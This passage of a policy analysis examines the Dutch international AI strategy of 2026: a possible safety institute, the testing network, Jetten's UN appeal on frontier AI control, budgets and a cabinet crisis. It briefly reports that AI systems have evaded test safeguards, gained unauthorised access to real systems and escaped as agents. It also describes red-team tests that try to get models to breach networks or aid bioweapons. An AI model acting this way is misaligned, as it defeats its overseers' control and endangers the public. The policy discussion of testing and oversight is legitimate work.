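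The members compare how they test AI and try to agree on methods. This matters because small differences in method can change the outcome of a test. If one laboratory gives a model ten attempts to break into a computer and another gives it a hundred, they may reach opposite conclusions about it. In joint exercises, members have tested models in languages including Japanese and Swahili, and have checked whether AI agents leak confidential information or help with fraud. Safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in other languages, so the Netherlands would have good reason to add Dutch to these tests.

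But the network can't demand access to a model or stop a release, and its members decide for themselves what to do with the results. The Netherlands is already connected to it indirectly, through the Commission. Separate membership would bring Dutch specialists into the technical work and give them regular contact with British and American colleagues.

In July the Netherlands was not yet a member. The ministers set no date for joining, and it is unclear whether the country has joined since. They also did not say who would represent it. Most members send a specialised institute, and the Netherlands has not decided whether to have one.

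### A Dutch AI safety institute

In the strategy, the cabinet promised to explore whether a Dutch institute was desirable and feasible, taking into account the bodies that already advise the government on AI. The Dutch word *veiligheid* means both safety and security, so it is unclear from the proposed name whether the institute would focus on accidents, attacks or both.

Prime minister Rob Jetten went further on 17 September. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported that he wanted a Dutch AI safety institute and welcomed a proposal from Laurens Dassen, the Volt leader who had questioned the cabinet in June. Jetten preferred to set it up with countries that already had one, such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) also reported his support. He spoke in the week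 of the annual budget debate, when the leader of a minority government has a strong reason to be friendly to opposition parties.

Seven weeks later the cabinet was still exploring the idea. Gore-Langton reported that the November AI vision names the UK's AI Security Institute as the model and mentions an advisory report due in December. That report had apparently not come out by 5 December. The cabinet has not reserved any money for an institute.

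The British institute sets a high standard. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many from leading AI companies and universities. It has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before their release, for instance by trying to get them to break into a simulated company network or help make a biological weapon. It also looks for ways around the models' safeguards. The companies give this access voluntarily, partly because the institute finds problems they have missed and partly because it can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks.

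A Dutch institute of the same size relative to the population would need about €20 million a year and about 25 technical staff. That is affordable, but testing a model takes as much work in a small country as in a large one, so a team of 25 would have to limit itself to one or two subjects.

**A new body** would be visible and independent, and foreign institutes and companies would know whom to contact. It would also take the longest to set up, because the government would have to find a director, build secure computer facilities and recruit people who can earn several times as much at an AI company. Some would probably come from TNO and the universities, so the country would gain less expertise than the new body did. OpenAI would not be obliged to let it test anything.

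**Existing institutes** could start testing advanced models within months. TNO has AI researchers, the National Cyber Security Centre understands attacks, and the intelligence services can handle secret information. France chose something similar in 2025, when it connected several existing organisations under one name instead of creating a new organisation. But testing could become a side task for everyone. The AIV had already complained that responsibility for AI was scattered across the Dutch government, and a network of part-time teams could make this worse.

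**A joint European institute**, which Jetten prefers, would share the costs and have a better chance of getting access. Within the EU, it could also use the law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them, a power the British institute lacks. But the UK is outside the EU, and four governments would have to agree on a location, a budget and how to handle secrets, which could easily take years.

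A combination would probably work best. A small team at an existing institute could specialise in a Dutch strength such as cybersecurity, represent the country in the international network and do some of its testing for the Commission. The government needs such a team even if it joins a larger European institute, because someone in The Hague has to understand the results and explain them to a hospital or a grid operator. If the advisers recommend a smaller copy of the British institute, they should explain how it would get access to the models.

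### Jetten at the United Nations

Four days after backing the institute, Jetten joined an international appeal, initiated by the leaders of Norway and Finland, to keep the most advanced AI under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They also cited warnings from scientists and company executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

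They made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

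The appeal launched on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, William Ruto of Kenya and Ursula von der Leyen. The Dutch government published the text the next day. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by then.

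Those absences are serious, because nearly all of the most advanced models come from the United States and China. Of the three countries Jetten had named as partners for an institute, only Germany signed. Canada and Singapore, two of the middle powers the cabinet later chose, also signed, but the other two, Japan and South Korea, were not on the list at the launch. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were on it, so the signatories were not a group of like-minded countries in the strategy's sense. That may be an advantage for an appeal about safety, because an escaped AI agent endangers both democracies and autocracies.

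Some of the coverage also made the text sound stronger than it is. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a report by news agency AFP, described it as a call for binding safety measures. The signatories used the word "mandatory" in a demand to companies, but they did not promise to pass laws. They asked UN members only to "explore" an institution, the verb the Dutch cabinet also uses for compute governance and the safety institute.

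Still, the appeal goes beyond the strategy. The signatories wrote that AI systems have already evaded safeguards, and insisted that AI remain under human direction and control. The ministers had written neither in July. Incident reports, verification and capability thresholds also give some content to the vague agreements in action line 3.4.

Jetten returned briefly to the subject in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 24 September. Jetten (2026), in *Toespraak minister-president Jetten tijdens de Algemene Vergadering van de Verenigde Naties 2026*, asked whether a small group of companies and countries should take all the decisions "while the rest of us simply look on". He called the UN the logical place to decide together and said that middle powers must take the lead in international cooperation. His argument was more about who has power over AI than about whether people can control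 it. Both matter, but a fairer distribution of power would not by itself make an unreliable system safe.

### Too slow, or too much state control?

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, thinks governments are moving too slowly. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed what leaders said in New York but wanted practical solutions. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to the appeal that Jetten had signed and called its proposals excellent first steps. But he wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI) until researchers know how to make it safe. He also asked for investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned governments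 not to protect companies from liability.

The Dutch government cannot do much about the first of these by itself, since no company at the forefront of AI is Dutch. Together with the rest of the EU, it could require such limits for access to the European market, but that would need new legislation, and companies might withhold their best models from Europe. Contributing to the verification hardware is more realistic. It fits the promise to explore compute governance, and the Netherlands has strong chip research and would not need anyone's permission.

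Dassen called the cabinet's November AI vision a "toothless tiger" because it had no budget, according to Gore-Langton. The criticism is fair when applied to the safety institute. The AIV had raised the idea of joining the network of such institutes in June 2025, and almost a year and a half later the cabinet was waiting for advice. A few months of study are defensible because a bad design would be hard to correct, but the cabinet could have paid for a small testing team in the meantime.

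Others fear that governments will get too much power over AI. The day after the appeal's launch, the right-wing Dutch opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard attacked Jetten in *Doodeng* (2026) ("Terrifying"), which presents the "public values" he invoked as a code word for censorship. According to the article, a state that decides which models to allow will create a digital Ministry of Truth, and ordinary citizens and independent developers will lose free access to AI.

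The appeal itself gives little support for this worry, since the signatories asked for tests of dangerous capabilities and wrote nothing about a model's political opinions or about closing access for citizens. But the worry has some basis. A government that can stop a release because a model helps with cyberattacks could later stop one because its output criticises the government, and some of the signatories do censor their own press. Mandatory tests could also be too expensive for small developers.

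The June suspension showed that a government can use this kind of power with hardly any explanation. Critics of state control and supporters of safety testing both have reason to want safeguards against that. A law could restrict testers to a short list of dangers, require them to publish their methods, and let developers and users challenge a decision in court.

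## Who carries the strategy out, and with what money?

All ministries will carry out the strategy, and each keeps its own responsibilities. On the last page, the ministers write that AI affects almost every area of policy, so the Netherlands can be effective abroad only if it presents one coherent narrative. They call central coordination a precondition but do not name a coordinator.

The foreign ministry will most likely carry out the strategy. The foreign minister was the first to sign the covering letter (Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, 2026), and Sjoerdsma, another signatory, works from the same ministry. The ministry also employs Harry Verweij, the country's first special envoy on AI. The Dutch government's *Visit by Ambassador-at-Large for AI, H.E. Harry Verweij* (2026) describes his meetings in Singapore in April, when the ministry was still consulting partners about the text. A year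 earlier, AI had been a side task for the ambassador for cyber and security, Ernst Noorman, who is listed as the ministry's speaker at a House round table in February 2025 (participants' list, *AI-diplomatie*).

An envoy can speak for the country abroad but cannot give orders to other ministries. Suppose a South Korean chipmaker wanted to buy a start-up in Eindhoven, ship the start-up's prototypes to Seoul and place its own researchers at a Dutch university. The economics ministry would review the purchase, Sjoerdsma would decide on any export licence, and the education ministry is responsible for the planned screening of researchers. Any of the three could stop the plan, even if Verweij had welcomed it in Seoul.

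Responsibility is just as scattered in The Hague. Aerdts, at the economics ministry, answers most of parliament's questions about AI and sent the November AI vision. In September Jetten took on the most visible diplomacy, and The Hague Insider reported that he wanted a coalition of European countries to move faster on international rules. His involvement helps, but a Dutch prime minister can't overrule a minister. Nicolaï (2026) had to address five members of the government to ask who would deal with an AI system that attacked other people's computers. Three of them, the ministers of defence, the interior and justice, had not signed the covering letter, although the strategy's action lines cover military AI and AI-driven attacks. The single contact point that the AIV asked for would at least give outsiders a place to start.

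### Training diplomats and reporting to parliament

The ministers want to invest in the AI knowledge of diplomats and other officials who work internationally. In its English press release, the Dutch government (2026) says the training should support "substantive dialogue with partners". The ministers also want diplomats to use AI responsibly in their own work, and to learn from foreign partners how to use it in running an organisation. The planned AI competence centre will help with this.

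Officials need this training. A diplomat in Washington who didn't know the difference between using a model and having its weights could not have challenged the legal basis of the American order in June. But the ministers don't specify how many officials will be trained, what they will be taught or what the budget is, so either an afternoon workshop or a year-long course would fulfil the promise.

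Parliament will receive a written progress report *tweejaarlijks*, which usually means every two years, although some Dutch speakers also use it for twice a year. The short English abstract, the Dutch government's *International AI strategy* (2026), does not cover reporting. On the usual reading, the first report is due around July 2028, more than half a year after the Dutch chairmanship of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers ends. It would be the only report MPs see before the EU presidency begins in July 2029.

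Two years is a long time in this field. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) sends the House a yearly letter on its International Cyber Strategy, as it promised MPs in a written consultation in October 2023, four months after publishing that strategy. MPs could ask for a yearly letter on the AI strategy too, which would cost almost nothing.

The ministers also plan to use each report to reconsider the strategy's goals and assumptions in light of new developments. This is sensible because nobody can predict what AI will be like in 2028, but it also lets them change the goals in the same document where they account for their progress.

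### How firm are the twelve action lines?

One way to test the commitments is to look for details that would let an outsider check, in some years, whether the government kept them. The table covers only forums or programmes, dates and results, because none of the action lines contains a sum of money.

| Action line | Named forum or programme | Date | Result an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
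| 1.1 Joint investment | Two EU action plans | None | None |
| 1.2 Market access | None | None | None |
| 1.3 Innovation partnerships | None | None | None |
| 1.4 Sustainable AI | A Dutch action programme and the Sustainable AI Coalition | None | None |
| 2.1 Managing dependencies | None | None | None |
| 2.2 Value chain partnerships | None | None | None |
| 2.3 Europe's voice | The EU's foreign and defence policies and the Dutch presidency | 2029 | AI becomes part of the EU's digital, cyber and security partnerships |
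| 2.4 Protecting capabilities | None | None | None |
| 3.1 International norms | The Council of Europe, REAIM and the UN expert group, among others | 2026 and 2027 | More countries join the approach based on the three texts |
| 3.2 Technical standards | The Capacity Building Journey and the AI Standards & Policy Network | None | The network exists and meets |
| 3.3 Rights and resilience | The international testing network, among others | None | The Netherlands joins the network; the cabinet decides on a safety institute |
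| 3.4 Response to threats | None | None | None |

Half of the action lines name a forum or programme, four contain a checkable result, and two have a date. Most of the checkable results are under responsible use, the goal the ministers put last. None are under competitiveness, which they put first, although exports and investment are much easier to count than the spread of norms.

Even the checkable results are fairly weak. The ministers do not say how many countries should join the approach in action line 3.1, so one new ratification of the framework convention would count as success. The promise in action line 2.2 to talk to AI companies more than before would be easy to check if the government published how often it has talked to them so far.

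The strategy promises to explore (*verkent*) three ideas, including the safety institute, and the ministers could keep any of these promises with a report that rejects the idea. It uses the firmer *zal* ("will") for three other plans: talking more to companies, using the EU presidency, and seeking to join the testing network. The Netherlands can take all three steps by itself, but the network's existing members decide whether to admit it.

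Most of the remaining commitments are in the present tense, which in Dutch can describe either current or intended actions. For example, "The Netherlands develops international partnerships", in action line 1.3, could refer to the existing pacts with Germany and France or to new ones. A reader who doesn't know the existing policy can't tell how much of the strategy is new.

Some of this vagueness is justified. A government that announced it wanted an agreement with Japan by March would weaken its position in the talks, and the Netherlands cannot promise that the 26 other EU members will agree with it. But the ministers control training, embassy staff and the number of trade missions, and could have set targets for these without revealing their negotiating position.

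### How four other governments organise it

Three months before the strategy appeared, Clingendael researchers Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026) compared the United Kingdom, Denmark, France and Singapore in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, a study for the foreign ministry. They wrote that the Netherlands now had to create a governance structure for the whole government that could make a comprehensive AI strategy work at home and in the EU.

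| Country | Who is in charge | How it works abroad | Weakness the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The technology ministry, with a unit for AI investments and partnerships with foreign companies; existing regulators apply existing law | Stays close to the United States; has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Risks to data privacy and sovereignty; withdrawal from efforts to reach international consensus |
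| Denmark | A digitalisation ministry, formed in 2022 from parts of three others | Has a separate strategy for technology diplomacy; sent the first ambassador to Silicon Valley | Limited international presence |
| France | Three existing ministries | Hosts large summits; promotes Mistral and other French companies | No central structure |
| Singapore | One digital ministry, whose Smart Nation initiative coordinates AI policy at home and abroad | Begins with technical cooperation between two countries, then seeks wider agreements | Heavy reliance on private initiatives |

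The Dutch arrangement most resembles the French one, in which several ministries are involved and no single body is in charge. This is less of a problem for France, which has set aside almost €2.5 billion for its AI strategy, has a well-known AI company, and can attract many heads of government to a summit. The Netherlands is smaller and has less money, so it has more to gain from good coordination.

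The researchers considered Singapore the most useful example because it is also small, cares about safe and ethical AI, and concentrates on a few sectors: manufacturing, finance, logistics and biomedical science. But Singapore's government can decide quickly and keep to its decisions for years, because one party has governed since 1959. The Netherlands is governed by coalitions, and in this case the coalition has no majority.

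The Clingendael researchers mainly advised the Netherlands to follow its own interests, priorities and niches and not copy anyone. They suggested research on preventing risks from language models and dual-use systems, and investment in technologies for which Dutch companies own valuable data. They also thought The Hague could become a centre for the legal governance of AI, because it is home to the International Court of Justice and the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The ministers adopted the idea of niches but left the courts out, which is a pity, because few other cities could make the same offer. The researchers also recommended using Clingendael's own diplomatic academy to train foreign officials, though the institute has an obvious interest in that suggestion.

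Heijmans and colleagues warned that most of the policies they described were too new to evaluate, so their study doesn't show which ones work. It also has no example of a country doing this without money, because all four countries it covers invest relatively heavily in AI. Even Denmark attached about €8.4 million to three of the four initiatives in its AI strategy, and its task force on AI in government aims to save at least 50 million working hours a year by 2035. The Danish funding and target both concern domestic policy, where targets are easier to set.

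Denmark's ambassador in Silicon Valley is the most relevant precedent for the promise to talk more to AI companies. Koopmans (2026), an expert at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, wants the Netherlands to go further. In *Het wordt tijd voor een diplomatieke post aan het Hof van Elon* ("It is time for a diplomatic post at the Court of Elon"), he asks why the country has an ambassador to the pope but no permanent representative at the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

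A diplomat in San Francisco would have given the cabinet a direct contact at Anthropic during the June suspension, but could not have ended it. Denmark later reduced its presence in Silicon Valley to make room for an EU office, as relations with the companies became more about regulation than business. A Dutch diplomat in that EU office would probably achieve more than a separate embassy, and would fit the ministers' wish for a single European voice.

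### What parliament has done with it

MPs and senators have rarely discussed the strategy since July, though they have often discussed AI. Neither chamber appears to have held a dedicated debate on it or adopted a motion about it by early December. It has come up mostly in passing, for instance when Aerdts cited it in her answers of 31 August about access to American models. Other written questions dealt with escaped AI agents, the safety of the leading companies' work and critical raw materials. Each concerns one of the action lines, but they did not cover which countries the ministers will approach first or who coordinates.

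Laurens Dassen has done the most to keep AI on the agenda. In September's annual general debate on the budget, he spoke almost exclusively about AI and questioned Jetten and the other party leaders about it. In *Denk ik aan AI, dan denk ik aan Laurens Dassen*, Van Grieken recalls that MPs eventually began to laugh at yet another question on the subject. Van Grieken, who directs the Dutch Debate Institute, is a local councillor for Jetten's party, D66, but judged that Dassen's persistence had worked. Jetten backed Dassen's proposal for a safety institute the same week.

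The Dutch cabinet answered Dassen's policy paper on AI on 25 September in its *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026). It agreed with him that the effects of AI would only grow and that the country must keep control of them. The House normally discusses such a paper in committee, where MPs can propose motions. That would be a good opportunity to ask for yearly reports or a named coordinator.

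On 3 November, the House adopted a motion for a different AI strategy. Bergshoeff (2026), in *Tweede Kamer wil landelijke AI-strategie voor mbo en hoger onderwijs*, reports that a large majority asked the government for a national strategy for vocational and higher education, with only the PVV and Forum for Democracy voting against. MPs could usefully have checked first what had happened to the strategy they requested in 2024.

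### The "toothless tiger"

Dassen explained why he had called the November AI vision a toothless tiger: "AI should be a top priority. It isn't if there is no budget." According to Gore-Langton, the vision's only funding figure was the €120 million for a European project, which was not new money.

The cabinet partly concedes the point in the vision, where it writes that infrastructure, talent and research need more "targeted and structural investment" but gives no amounts. Aerdts defended the vision as a choice of direction, saying that the Netherlands doesn't have to be able to do everything itself but wants to decide for itself where it is going. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants a Dutch rival to OpenAI, but a poor one to Dassen, because choosing a direction means little without the money to follow it.

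The criticism applies less fully to the July strategy, because much of the cost of diplomacy is salaries and travel, which the ministries already pay for. Verweij can visit Singapore, the foreign ministry can train its staff, and the Netherlands can seek to join the testing network without a new budget. Other parts of the strategy will need money that nobody has promised. Large European projects require co-financing, a safety institute needs staff and secure computers, and poorer countries that want help with AI will compare the Dutch offer with what China gives them.

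The government's lack of a majority in parliament may partly explain the missing money. The three coalition parties, D66, the VVD and the CDA, have 66 of the 150 seats in the House. They can send parliament a strategy without opposition support, but they need at least ten opposition votes to pass a budget. They therefore have to negotiate any extra money for AI with parties that have other priorities.

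### The November crisis

Such a negotiation almost brought down the cabinet in the week after it published the November AI vision. D66 and the CDA had made a deal on the 2027 tax plan with two opposition parties, the left-wing PRO and Dassen's Volt. The deal would raise the tax on wealth by €1 billion and use the money to lower income tax. The right-wing liberal VVD said this broke the coalition agreement.

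On Thursday 12 November the VVD's MPs voted against their own cabinet's tax plan, which passed with 76 votes, the smallest possible majority. It would have failed without the vote of Dassen, Volt's only MP. That day NPO Radio 1 described the cabinet as about to fall. The next day the VVD leader, Dilan Yesilgöz, called the minority cabinet a "failed experiment".

After four days of talks, the three parties in the Jetten cabinet announced late on Monday 16 November that they had restored trust and would continue together, according to *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on* (Gore-Langton, 2026). They had considered breaking up the coalition or continuing without the VVD, but rejected both. They also asked Sybrand Buma, vice-president of the Council of State and a former CDA leader, for advice on working with the opposition.

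Jetten admitted the next morning that he had been "too optimistic" about finding broad support, according to *Jetten admits mistakes as VVD ministers back tax plan* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The VVD's ministers would now defend the plan its MPs had rejected. *VVD will support tax plan in Senate as cabinet avoids collapse* (Darroch, 2026) reported that the party's nine senators also intended to vote for it and that a debate was scheduled for 7 December.

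The cabinet was therefore still fully in office in early December, but few people expected it to last until the first progress report in 2028. Even before the vote, Vrij Nederland's *Wat wordt de exit-strategie van premier Jetten?* (2026) had argued that the only question was when the cabinet would fall, since the governing parties agreed on almost nothing. It nearly fell within two weeks of the article. But the crisis also showed that all three parties preferred an unhappy coalition to the alternatives.

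### What could a caretaker cabinet do?

If the cabinet fell, its ministers would stay on as caretakers until a new government took over. No Dutch law lists what caretakers may do, but by convention they handle current business and urgent matters and avoid major new choices. The House can declare a subject "controversial", and the cabinet then normally leaves decisions on it to its successor.

This would change little for most of the strategy. Caretaker ministers can attend EU meetings, decide on export licences, train diplomats and answer questions from MPs. They can also act forcefully when they consider something urgent, as the caretaker economics minister did in September 2025 by taking control of Nexperia's major decisions.

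The strategy is a good example of how caretaker ministers continue work but leave difficult decisions to the next government. The previous cabinet fell in June 2025, two weeks before the AIV published its advice, and Jetten's took office the following February. In the almost nine months between, caretaker ministers announced that a strategy was coming and replied to the AIV. But in that reply the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs left the level of ambition to the strategy, and so in practice to the next government.

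The Netherlands would probably again put off deciding whether to found a safety institute, whether to fund the Franco-German Frontier AI initiative, and which countries to choose as long-term partners. If the cabinet fell in the spring of 2027 and the next one took as long to form, caretakers would represent the country throughout its chairmanship of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. They could still chair meetings and press other governments to ratify the framework convention, but those governments might wonder whether the next Dutch cabinet would care as much.

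A new cabinet could keep the strategy, rewrite it or quietly drop it. Dropping it would be easy, because the ministers attached no law, budget or organisation to it that a successor would have to dismantle. Commitments that others expect the Netherlands to keep, such as its membership of Pax Silica and its posts in European bodies, are the most likely to survive.
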